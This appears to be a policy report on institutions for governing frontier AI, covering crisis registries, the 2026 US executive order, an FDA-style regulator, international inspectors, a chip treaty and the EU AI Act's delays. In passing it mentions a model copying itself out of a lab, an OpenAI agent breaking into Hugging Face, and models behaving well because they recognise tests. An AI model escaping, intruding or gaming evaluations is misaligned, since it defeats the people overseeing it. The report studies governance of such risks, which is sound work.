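An independent panel with rotating members would first write a set of scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans, point out gaps and suggest improvements. Drills and real incidents would show which scenarios needed rewriting.

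For example, a developer might plan to ask cloud providers to switch off any machine running an escaped model. The provider might plan to switch off a customer's machines only when a government agency asks, and the agency might plan to wait until the developer has confirmed what happened. Each plan is sensible by itself, but together they could waste the first day of the emergency, a problem that somebody reading all three could spot in an afternoon.

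Mengesha draws on three existing systems:

- **Infrastructure:** each important sector of the American economy has a federal agency that brings its companies together. The Treasury does this for finance and the Energy Department for energy.
- **Pandemics:** under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency.
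- **Nuclear safety:** the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, which runs up to 7, the rating given to Chernobyl and Fukushima. Officials in different countries can use it without first arguing about what the words mean.

AI incidents are harder to classify. A model that has copied itself onto an outside server but cannot improve itself might be a curiosity or the start of a catastrophe, and a cyberattack could turn into a biological emergency if it disabled a laboratory's safety systems. The older systems also improved over decades of real accidents, but Mengesha thinks AI accidents could be too severe and too fast for people to learn that way. Even the older systems have trouble getting members to keep their promises. Many governments that accepted the health regulations have been slow to build the capacity to carry them out.

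The registry could begin with little authority. It would need scenarios, a few organisations willing to file plans, someone to review them and regular exercises. Mengesha doubts that rival countries would agree on a global registry now, and proposes starting with national registries or agreements between friendly governments, with procedures compatible enough for the registries to be joined later. The main dangers are that organisations file impressive plans they cannot carry out, or assume that having a plan means they are prepared, though the exercises would expose some of this.

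Mengesha also suggests stronger incentives, including bonds that organisations would forfeit if they failed to act as promised. Suppose a developer has promised to take its best model offline after an escape, which would cost it $200 million. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the registry will find it broke its promise, it would need to have more than $400 million at stake for keeping the promise to be cheaper. Someone would also need the power to investigate whether an escape had happened, so a registry with bonds large enough to work would be close to being a regulator.

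### What Washington considered in May and signed in June

The US government briefly considered a much stronger body. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the administration might issue an executive order requiring developers to show that new models were safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, describes this as a sharp reversal for an administration that had attacked its predecessor's plans for AI oversight. The next day the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly reassured the technology industry, according to Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess*.

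The order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May was far weaker. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a model up to 90 days before release, and a clause stated that nothing in that part of the order authorised compulsory licensing. Even so, the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Axios reports that since the previous evening Trump had spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser. Sacks reportedly shared a fear in the industry that voluntary reviews would become a licensing requirement in practice. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

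Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) notes that twelve days later Trump signed an order almost identical to the leaked draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable differences. The order would give the government up to 30 days of access instead of 90, and it adds the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult.

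Under the signed order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government helps select. Just Security points out that the 30 days come before the release to these partners, not before public release as some press reports suggested. The partners could have the model to themselves for much longer, so officials might influence who gets it well after the 30 days end.

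All of this depends on developers agreeing to take part. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* doubts that the order will change much in practice, because most leading developers already had testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that even a voluntary review has drawbacks, such as later launches and officials who can favour some companies over others. They still prefer it to private, case-by-case access arrangements with no stable rules. They also fear that a government without a settled process will overreact after the first serious AI attack.

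### A regulator that works like the FDA

A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The company first tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, and then needs the FDA's permission to test it on people, usually in three stages with growing numbers of patients. The agency's reviewers study the results and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a possible equivalent for AI. A developer would notify the government before a very large training run and, in time, submit evidence that the run was acceptably safe. It would have to protect the model from theft during training. Auditors would check how large data centres were using their chips, to make sure nobody was secretly training a frontier model. Outside experts would test the finished model, and the regulator could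 block its release. A company that did not comply could lose the right to buy large numbers of advanced chips.

Belfield would apply these rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. The White House's test of hacking ability measures the danger more directly. It would catch a dangerous model trained with little computing power, but only after its training. Outsiders also cannot check whether officials apply the test fairly, because it is classified.

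Drugs are easier to approve than AI models. A drug is a fixed substance, and most of its harm falls on the people who take it. A model has a huge number of uses and can harm people who have never used it, and attackers keep looking for ways to misuse it after testing ends. Rob van der Veer, a security specialist whom Goldman quotes, thinks models will remain fragile however much testing they get, so people should design the systems around them to cope when they fail.

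Developers also run their models in-house long before selling them. The OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test, so an agency that examined models only just before release would have been too late. Belfield's earlier checks would give a regulator a chance to notice such a risk, but the regulator would also be much more deeply involved in a company's research.

The benefit of letting a regulator refuse models depends on how accurate its tests are. Suppose that one new model in 50 is dangerous, and that the tests catch 80 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flag 10 per cent of safe ones. For every 50 models, the regulator would on average block 0.8 dangerous ones and 4.9 safe ones, so about six out of every seven blocked models would be safe. Blocking the flagged models could still be worthwhile, but only if releasing a dangerous model did more than six times as much harm as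 blocking a safe one. If the tests caught 95 per cent of dangerous models and flagged only 1 per cent of safe ones, about two-thirds of the blocked models would be dangerous.

The numbers are made up, but current tests for loss of control are probably closer to the first case than the second, since a model may behave well because it recognises the test. This does not rule out vetting, because a catastrophe could easily be thousands of times worse than a delay, but it suggests that a regulator should often respond to a bad result by asking for more tests or safeguards instead of banning the model, as Belfield proposes.

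The regulator would also need enough staff to keep up with new models. Belfield expected developers to carry out frontier training runs only once or twice a year, so the burden would be light. But Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, about six models would be under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30 days.

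The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. In January 2026, Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it. By Belfield's 2024 estimate, a single frontier training run costs $10–100 million, counting only part of the price of the chips. Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's reviewing, and AI developers could do the same, though an agency that depends on fees may become too eager to please the companies that pay them.

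Some people want a Department of AI. Under the June order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA share responsibility for the voluntary framework and must consult at least three other offices. A department could put one person in charge and bring scattered experts together, as Congress tried to do when it merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001. But a new department would not automatically have any power over AI companies. Congress would still have to decide whether it could block a release, and a small independent agency could use that power just as well. A cabinet department would also be more exposed to the sort of last-minute telephone calls that stopped the May order.

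### International inspectors

A national regulator cannot inspect a laboratory in another country, so Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The IAEA writes standards for nuclear facilities, inspects them and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The AI agency would do the same three jobs for AI, so that countries that accepted inspections would also get help using the technology.

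The agency would develop in stages. National AI safety institutes would first test models separately and compare results. Governments would agree on common standards, and the agency would check whether companies had published what they promised and met their own security standards. Later it would monitor computing remotely, and eventually its inspectors might visit data centres. Because companies will fear for their trade secrets, Belfield would have inspectors visit only the largest sites and check only that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. The same fear led the American pharmaceutical industry to lobby in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons.

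Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If someone has tampered with 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one tampered chip (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>), even if the centre has a million chips. Inspectors could also verify roughly where a chip is by timing its answer to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, because the network may just be busy. Neither method would find a data centre built from chips that the inspectors did not know about.

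Belfield replies to three objections to copying the IAEA:

- *Governments do not agree about how dangerous AI is.* Belfield sees considerable agreement that frontier AI could threaten national security and expects tests to supply more evidence. Agreement that a danger exists still falls well short of agreement to admit foreign inspectors.
- *AI is software, so there is nothing to inspect.* Belfield accepts this for a finished model but points out that training one takes enormous numbers of chips and as much electricity as a city.
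- *The IAEA failed.* According to Belfield, most assessments find that it did well at setting standards, promoting nuclear energy and catching violations.

The reply about software applies only to training. Inspectors can weigh a country's enriched uranium and notice if some is missing, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. The agency could therefore be fairly good at detecting a secret training run but very bad at finding a stolen model.

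The nuclear system also included both superpowers. The Soviet Union helped to found the IAEA, while Belfield thinks an AI agency would more likely consist of the United States and its allies, without China. Such an agency could stop its members from undercutting each other on safety, but it would not cover the rivalry between the United States and China, which worries people most. It could also take a long time to build. The IAEA opened in 1957 but did not have a model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

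### A treaty on chips

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the IAEA more influence because its members may not export nuclear material to countries that do not accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield proposes an equivalent Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not export large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the AI agency had not found compliant.

The first step would be a register that gave every advanced chip an identity number. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start it: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The register would record each sale, and the last recorded owner would be responsible if a chip disappeared. Manufacturers could then build in features that revealed a chip's location, limited how many chips could work together or stopped a chip from running without regular approval. Members would cut off countries that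 refused to join only as the last step.

In some ways chips are easier to control than uranium. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, nearly all in the United States or allied countries, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Advanced AI chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that stockpiled them would soon need more. Only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip, so the treaty would leave almost all of the chip trade unaffected.

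Belfield acknowledges that the treaty would reward smuggling and encourage countries to develop their own chips or train models with less computing power. It would divide countries into those allowed to have the technology and those not, and people have long made the same complaint about the nuclear treaty. China might see it as hostile, although Belfield argues that it would offer China a way out of existing American export controls.

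Those controls provide some evidence of how much a treaty could do. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. More than three years later, as GLM-5.2 showed, Chinese developers were only months behind the frontier. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but they have not kept China from building very capable models. A threat to withhold chips is therefore more likely to persuade a country with no chip industry than to persuade China, whose participation matters most.

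### One joint project

Belfield's fourth institution would build AI itself. The American government, allied governments and the leading AI and chip companies would train frontier models together. People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", but Belfield prefers to compare it with the F-35 fighter aircraft, which the United States developed with a private contractor and several allies. CERN's physics has little military value, so rival countries can share it.

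The partners would first order the next generation of AI chips in advance. They would then build a computing centre, probably in the United States, and train one frontier model as a trial, with thorough testing before, during and after training. Members could use the model over the internet or run copies at licensed sites. If the trial went well, the partners would build larger centres and bring in the remaining private and national projects. Chip companies might eventually sell their most advanced chips only to the partnership, which would give it a near-monopoly.

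The main practical reason for sharing is cost. In 2024 Belfield estimated that if past trends continued, the price of a frontier training run would rise from $10–100 million to $10–100 billion within a decade, roughly doubling every year. The computing centre would typically cost about ten times as much as the run. By 2030 the largest centre might need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. That is comparable to the F-35, which had an initial cost of $400 billion by Belfield's figure and became notorious for delays and overspending. But Belfield thinks the biggest companies might be able to afford it, and as long as private investors are willing to pay, cost gives governments little reason to take over.

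Belfield compares the joint project with a private project and a purely American one on seven qualities. The joint project ranks first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. It ranks second on security, behind the American project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and the comparison leaves out private companies under a strong regulator, although the same paper proposes such a regulator. Regulated private companies are probably the most realistic alternative, and they might achieve much of the safety gain without a monopoly.

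The joint project ranks well on safety and misuse partly because several governments would take part in its decisions. This is in some tension with Belfield's later prediction that the United States would make the decisions and at best consult its allies. The allies could threaten to leave and take their money, chips or scientists with them, which is a real check but much weaker than a vote.

Tight security would have drawbacks, in addition to the danger of putting so much power in so few hands. To protect a model from foreign intelligence services, staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, get permission to travel to conferences and reveal details of their finances and private lives. Belfield expects this to slow research and make it harder to recruit people. Secrecy can also hide mistakes. During the Cold War, it contributed to American panic over a nonexistent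 "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

### Which risks need which body

The table gives the least powerful body that seems adequate for each shared risk.

| Shared risk | Body that seems adequate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws found by AI | Clearinghouse, with money for repairs | Most owners want to fix them |
| An escaped model or a large AI attack in progress | Registry of crisis plans, with drills | Many organisations must act together, fast |
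| Theft of a dangerous model | National regulator that enforces security standards | Thieves choose the least careful company |
| Release of a model that could help make a biological weapon | National regulator that can delay a release | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Loss of control | National regulator with access during training and in-house use | The harm can begin before release |
| A race between countries | International inspectors, perhaps with a treaty on chips | No national regulator can bind a rival country |
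| Too little safety research | Shared research fund | One good result can help everyone |

The middle rows are the most debatable. Companies could agree on security standards, but Belfield doubts they would adopt the strictest ones unless their competitors had to as well, because the standards are expensive and unpopular with staff. To guard against loss of control, the power to inspect laboratories is easier to justify at present than the power to forbid training runs, because a regulator with poor tests would often forbid the wrong ones.

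A national regulator would only partly address theft, dangerous releases and loss of control, because each could begin in a country without one. International inspectors would help if the countries that build frontier AI let them in. None of these risks clearly requires a single joint project. The case for one would be strongest if private developers proved impossible to supervise, but no government has seriously tried to supervise them yet.

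## Regulatory lag, and the case for several bodies instead of one

A regulator that can delay a release or inspect a laboratory is useful only if it acts in time. Critics of centralisation argue that AI changes faster than a central body can learn what is happening, reach agreement and act, and that its mistakes bind everyone. These problems make each other worse. A central body could be slow without doing much harm if its rules stayed sensible for decades, or err often if it corrected itself within weeks. But a slow body in a fast-moving field could keep everyone under a bad rule for years, with no other authority trying something different.

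### Noticing, deciding and enforcing

Regulatory lag is the delay between a change in technology and the rules that address it. Regulators have to notice the change, decide how to respond and enforce the decision, and they can lose time at each stage.

Regulators can be slow to notice incidents, however good the law is. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese news report on the EU's new powers, describes his complaint.

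Deciding takes longest when many parties have to agree. Enforcement then needs staff, technical standards and people who know how to test a model, and lawmakers often give companies extra time to comply. The EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. For models released before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). They may have withdrawn many of those models by then.

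Centralisation can shorten some of these delays and lengthen others. One office that receives every incident report will probably spot a pattern sooner than twenty offices that each receive a few. But a body that needs the consent of a hundred governments will decide more slowly than any one of them. The speed of enforcement depends more on money and staff than on the number of bodies.

### Too early or too late

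Regulators could try to avoid lag by acting before a technology spreads. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem with this, now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The two-digit year followed this pattern. Chesterman's example of acting too early is the American limits on stem-cell research in 2001, after which the country fell behind. His example of waiting too long is two decades of inaction over the harms of social media.

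Suppose a precaution would cost 10 today. If regulators wait and the technology turns out to be harmful, the damage and the late repair will cost 50. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of harm is below 20 per cent (10 ÷ 50). If the damage and repair would cost 500, waiting is cheaper only if the chance is below 2 per cent.

So the answer to the dilemma depends on the kind of AI. A company can replace a biased hiring program fairly quickly, which makes it more reasonable to wait for evidence. Nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous model, so even a small chance of disaster may justify an early rule. But this assumes that the rule works, and early on regulators may not know that either. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct, which is harder for a body that needs years to reach agreement.

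### The EU AI Act as a test case

The AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI with one law for many countries, and its timetable is easy to compare with the progress of AI.

| Date | EU law | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | |
| November 2022 | Negotiations continue | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| June 2024 | Lawmakers sign the Act | |
| September 2024 | Act has been in force for a month | OpenAI releases its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering |
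| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes an amendment | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro |
| April 2026 | Negotiations on the amendment continue | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
| July 2026 | Amendment takes effect | OpenAI agent breaks into Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models | |
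| December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems built into products | |

The last two rows result from the amendment. Stand-alone high-risk systems include software used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement, as the National Law Review explains. Their developers were due to comply from August 2026 and now have sixteen more months. AI built into products such as medical devices got an extra year. The first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the law.

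AI improved a lot in that time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many AI benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. It dates the change to April 2024, two months before lawmakers signed the Act. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI systems can reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had more or less mastered the test fifteen months later, which is slightly less time than the EU's postponement will last.

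A new model does not automatically make a rule obsolete, although the number of new models also makes the EU look slow. The amendment took about eight months from proposal to taking effect. At the rate Frazier and Rozenshtein observed, six models in three months, companies would have released about sixteen in that time. But a duty to check hiring software for bias, for example, is as sensible for a model released in 2026 as for one released in 2021.

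Lag does real damage when a change in technology undermines the design of the law. This happened to the AI Act in 2022. The original proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, but ChatGPT had no single intended use. Lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models in a hurry, late in the legislative process.

### Which part of the EU was late

The reasons for the postponement complicate the case against central bodies. The European Parliament and Council's amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that member states had been slow to set up their own authorities. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for enforcement, although the deadline had been the previous August.

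The central part of the system kept to its timetable. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that postponing the high-risk duties does not directly affect the power of the Commission's AI Office to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

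Admittedly, the AI Office had the easier job, since sending questions takes less preparation than creating a new authority in every country. It also has few people to read the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 staff, while *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) gives 38 for the new enforcement team. Either figure is roughly one person per company. Lawfare cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

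Even a well-staffed office could be too slow in an emergency. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system that only the office can supervise, the amendment gives the office up to four months to say whether it will. By comparison, the OpenAI agent was inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days.

The EU's experience gives more support to the other half of the objection, that a central mistake binds everyone. The timetable proved unworkable in 27 countries at once, and none of them could change it alone. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the duties it postponed would have applied. Companies had known since a political agreement in May that a delay was probably coming, but the careful ones had presumably spent money on meeting the old date.

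On the other hand, the same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment. That was much faster than the original law, though still a long wait for victims.

### What older institutions suggest

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) give the fullest comparison of central and scattered governance for AI. They focus on international bodies and treat centralisation as a matter of degree. World trade is highly centralised because most of its rules come under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate treaties deal with the environment. They draw six considerations from such cases, of which two favour a central body, two count against it and two could go either way.

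*Political power* is the first advantage. The WTO is so influential that people negotiating environmental treaties have avoided measures that might conflict with its rules. The UN's environment programme has no comparable authority over environmental treaties, which have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase down HFCs until 2016. But an AI body with the WTO's influence might discourage other organisations from making safety rules if it cared mainly about trade or innovation.

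The second advantage is *efficiency and participation*. Every separate body needs its own staff, meetings and reports. Rich governments can afford to attend all the meetings, but poor ones and charities often cannot. Companies can also afford to attend, so industry may end up with too much influence if its critics are absent. Several AI bodies would also have to compete for the same scarce technical experts.

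*Slowness and brittleness* count against centralisation. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 per cent tariff cut, while the trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. The later talks also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO, so membership alone does not explain the difference. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took about three years to negotiate and more than seven to come into force. Cihon and colleagues expect negotiations to be especially slow when a few countries have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI.

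A single body may be brittle, meaning that it may be unable to adapt once it exists. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming itself in the 1990s. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target. Critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of yielding to corporate influence during the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009. If a prominent AI body failed, governments might lose confidence in better proposals, and if it survived without achieving much, it could stand in the way of a replacement. Several bodies would all have to fail at once to do as much damage. But several bodies may be easier for powerful companies and countries to capture than for weaker ones to defend, since the powerful can send people to every meeting.

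The other disadvantage is the trade-off between *breadth and depth*, meaning that a treaty can usually attract many members only if its rules are weak. Negotiators kept most of the 2015 Paris climate agreement free of legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States has since left twice, even though the agreement was weakened to include it. The countries whose membership in an AI treaty would matter most would also be the hardest to persuade.

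*Forum shopping* means choosing whichever body is likely to give the answer one wants. In disputes over intellectual property, rich countries moved the discussion from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the objections of developing countries. Forum shopping can also help a good cause. When talks on landmines stalled in one UN forum, campaigners and sympathetic governments moved the talks elsewhere and secured a treaty banning the mines. In 2018, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7, and the panel's supporters took the idea to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. A central body would make such moves harder, and whether that helps depends on how good the body is.

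Finally, a single body can help *policy coordination* by keeping its rules consistent, but separate bodies sometimes manage this by themselves. Various trade agreements came together in the WTO, for example, although this took decades.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be worth having, but a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They did not think the choice was urgent, and suggested watching whether the existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps without being told to.

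Their examples illustrate the trade-offs well but cannot show how often each outcome occurs, because they are not a systematic sample of institutions. The WTO, their best example of central power, has also proved brittle. Its appeals court stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges, and the EU, China and others then set up a substitute among themselves. A powerful member can disable a central body, but members who still want it to work can sometimes improvise a replacement.

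Nearly seven years later, there is a partial answer to whether the existing AI bodies fill gaps. These separate bodies have been active, but mostly where agreement was easy. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred belonged to none. A new UN scientific panel on AI met for the first time in July 2026. There are still no agreed international limits on AI systems that people could not control or contain, which Chesterman considers the most serious gap.

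### The polycentric alternative

Some people see the scattered system as an advantage. Elinor Ostrom favoured polycentric governance, in which several independent bodies adjust to one another, for the climate as well as for pastures and irrigation. Its supporters hope that the bodies will try different rules, copy what works and cover for each other's failures.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that 2025 ended the hope of one coherent global system. It argues that the EU, China, American states and dozens of countries are building incompatible rules, and that the institutions that use AI, such as banks, drug laboratories and city governments, will make the important decisions. This is plausible for those uses, because a bank regulator knows more about lending than a global AI agency would, and a poor rule for credit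 scoring mostly hurts the country that adopts it. But the article is about AI adoption and explicitly sets aside chips and data centres, so it says little about theft of a dangerous model or loss of control, where one country's poor rule could hurt everyone.

Klein and Patrick (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment, also expect several overlapping institutions rather than a single one. Their forecast looks accurate so far, but it isn't necessarily an endorsement of fragmentation.

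Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, offer a way to choose issue by issue. They ask whether harm crosses borders, whether companies could escape a rule by moving, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether different countries' systems need to work together. On these grounds they find a strong case for international coordination in five of the nine areas they studied:

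- oversight of companies that rent out computing power
- ways to trace where digital content came from
- evaluation of models
- monitoring of incidents
- procedures for managing risk

Dennis and colleagues find lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, the origins of training data, bias and the distribution of chips. The finding on chips is in tension with Belfield's proposed chip treaty. Their five areas also mostly require shared information and methods, and many separate bodies could adopt a common test without any one of them having authority over the others.

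### When a second body helps

Whether several bodies are safer than one depends on whether only one of them has to succeed or all of them do. Suppose four regulators each have a 70 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous flaw in a model. If they work independently and share what they find, the chance that at least one notices is over 99 per cent (1 − 0.3<sup>4</sup>). Redundancy helps a great deal in a best-shot problem like this, where one success is enough.

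Now suppose that thieves could steal a model from any of four countries, and each country's regulator has a 70 per cent chance of enforcing good security. The chance that all four succeed is only 24 per cent (0.7<sup>4</sup>). In a weakest-link problem like this, each additional regulator that has to succeed lowers the overall chance of success. A single regulator for all four countries would have a 70 per cent chance of success, but its failure would affect all four.

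The first calculation is too optimistic if the regulators use the same tests or rely on the same company's reports, because they will then tend to miss the same things. Redundancy requires them to work differently from one another, and they can easily lose that difference when they adopt common standards to save companies trouble.

Experiments also suit some risks much better than others. If two states adopt different rules for hiring software, researchers can compare results for thousands of applicants within a year or two. Regulators cannot find the best rule against engineered pathogens by comparing outbreaks between countries, because such disasters are too rare to provide enough evidence. A failed experiment could also kill people far outside the country that ran it.

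Separate bodies also lag. Most EU member states missed the deadline for naming a contact point, and social media companies operated for two decades without effective rules, although every country was free to make its own. Having many regulators makes it more likely that one will act early, but it can also let each wait for another to act.

### Designs for a faster central body

Much of the objection assumes that a central body would be large, have a broad remit and change its rules by renegotiating them. Cihon and colleagues themselves say that brittleness depends more on design than on centralisation. In *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), Maas again argues that many approaches will be too static unless they can adapt. Other fields have tried several ways to make a central body faster, with mixed results.

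*A narrow mandate* has perhaps the best record. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check only whether the country's oversight met a minimum standard. Members could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. Aviation already works in a similar way. In 2021 the United States judged that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add new American routes until 2023, when the authority passed. This gave Mexico a strong reason to improve without an international body having to inspect every airline. The same pressure would work less well on the United States or China, because few countries could do without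 their AI.

The Montreal Protocol is another success with a narrow mandate, and Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without every country ratifying the change. But the narrow mandate was also partly responsible for the trouble with HFCs, since a treaty about ozone gave its members little reason to worry about the climate.

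*Delegated technical standards* let experts update the details without a new law. For example, the AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the Commission can change this figure itself, which should save years if it becomes outdated. But the EU also left the detailed standards for high-risk systems to outside committees, and the standards were late, which was a main reason for the postponement. A law that depends on experts' work therefore also needs a simpler rule to fall back on if they don't finish in time.

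*Emergency powers* allow a body to act before everyone agrees. The WHO declared H1N1 an international emergency in April 2009, the same month that laboratories identified the virus. The pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, and the episode led to the accusations of corporate influence. A central body can decide within days, but a fast decision rests on little evidence and may look foolish later. The AI Office can now order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but it has held this power for only four months, so the power has no real track record yet.

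*End dates* make lawmakers reconsider a body or rule after a few years. The Y2K bodies closed on time, but the problem they existed for had ended. AI will not stop being dangerous when a law expires. If lawmakers could not agree on a renewal, the country might lose its only regulator during a crisis. Companies that disliked the rules would also have an incentive to block renewal. It would be safer to let specific restrictions expire unless lawmakers renewed them, while keeping the staff, the reporting duties and the power to inspect.

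## Competition between companies and between states

Even a quick and flexible regulator would affect how companies and countries compete. Critics object that central rules can keep new companies out, favour the firms that help to write them and give rivals an excuse to collude. Critics also warn that a country limiting its own AI developers may fall behind one that does not. These concerns can lead to conflicting policies, because someone worried about markets wants several strong American developers to compete, while someone worried about China might be willing to merge them into one.

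### Entry costs and regulatory capture

Many compliance costs are roughly the same whatever a company's size. A rule that cost every developer $10 million a year in audits, lawyers and security staff would take 0.1 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue were $10 billion, but half if it were $20 million. If the rule drives the small company out of business, the large one may gain more from the reduced competition than it spent on compliance.

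There is little evidence on what AI rules cost developers of different sizes. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) told the New York City Council on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the council's AI bills could impose heavy burdens. Tomkowitz added that most small businesses in New York are concerned about a patchwork of state laws. But that concern doesn't show how much the rules would cost, and most of these businesses use AI rather than develop it. The EU's 2018 privacy law offers a better hint. After it took effect, websites dropped many of their smaller technology suppliers but mostly kept Google.

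The complaint about a patchwork of rules is also partly an argument for centralisation, because a company that has to follow federal, state and city rules would save money if one national rule replaced them all.

Lawmakers can spare small developers by setting a threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small company with a dangerous model then has lighter duties too.

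Regulatory capture is harder to prevent, because a regulator needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate. Companies can also use safety rules to disguise self-interest. In 1980, American makers of steel tubing for electrical wires recruited over 200 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic tubing. They won the vote, but a plastics company sued and won in the Supreme Court.

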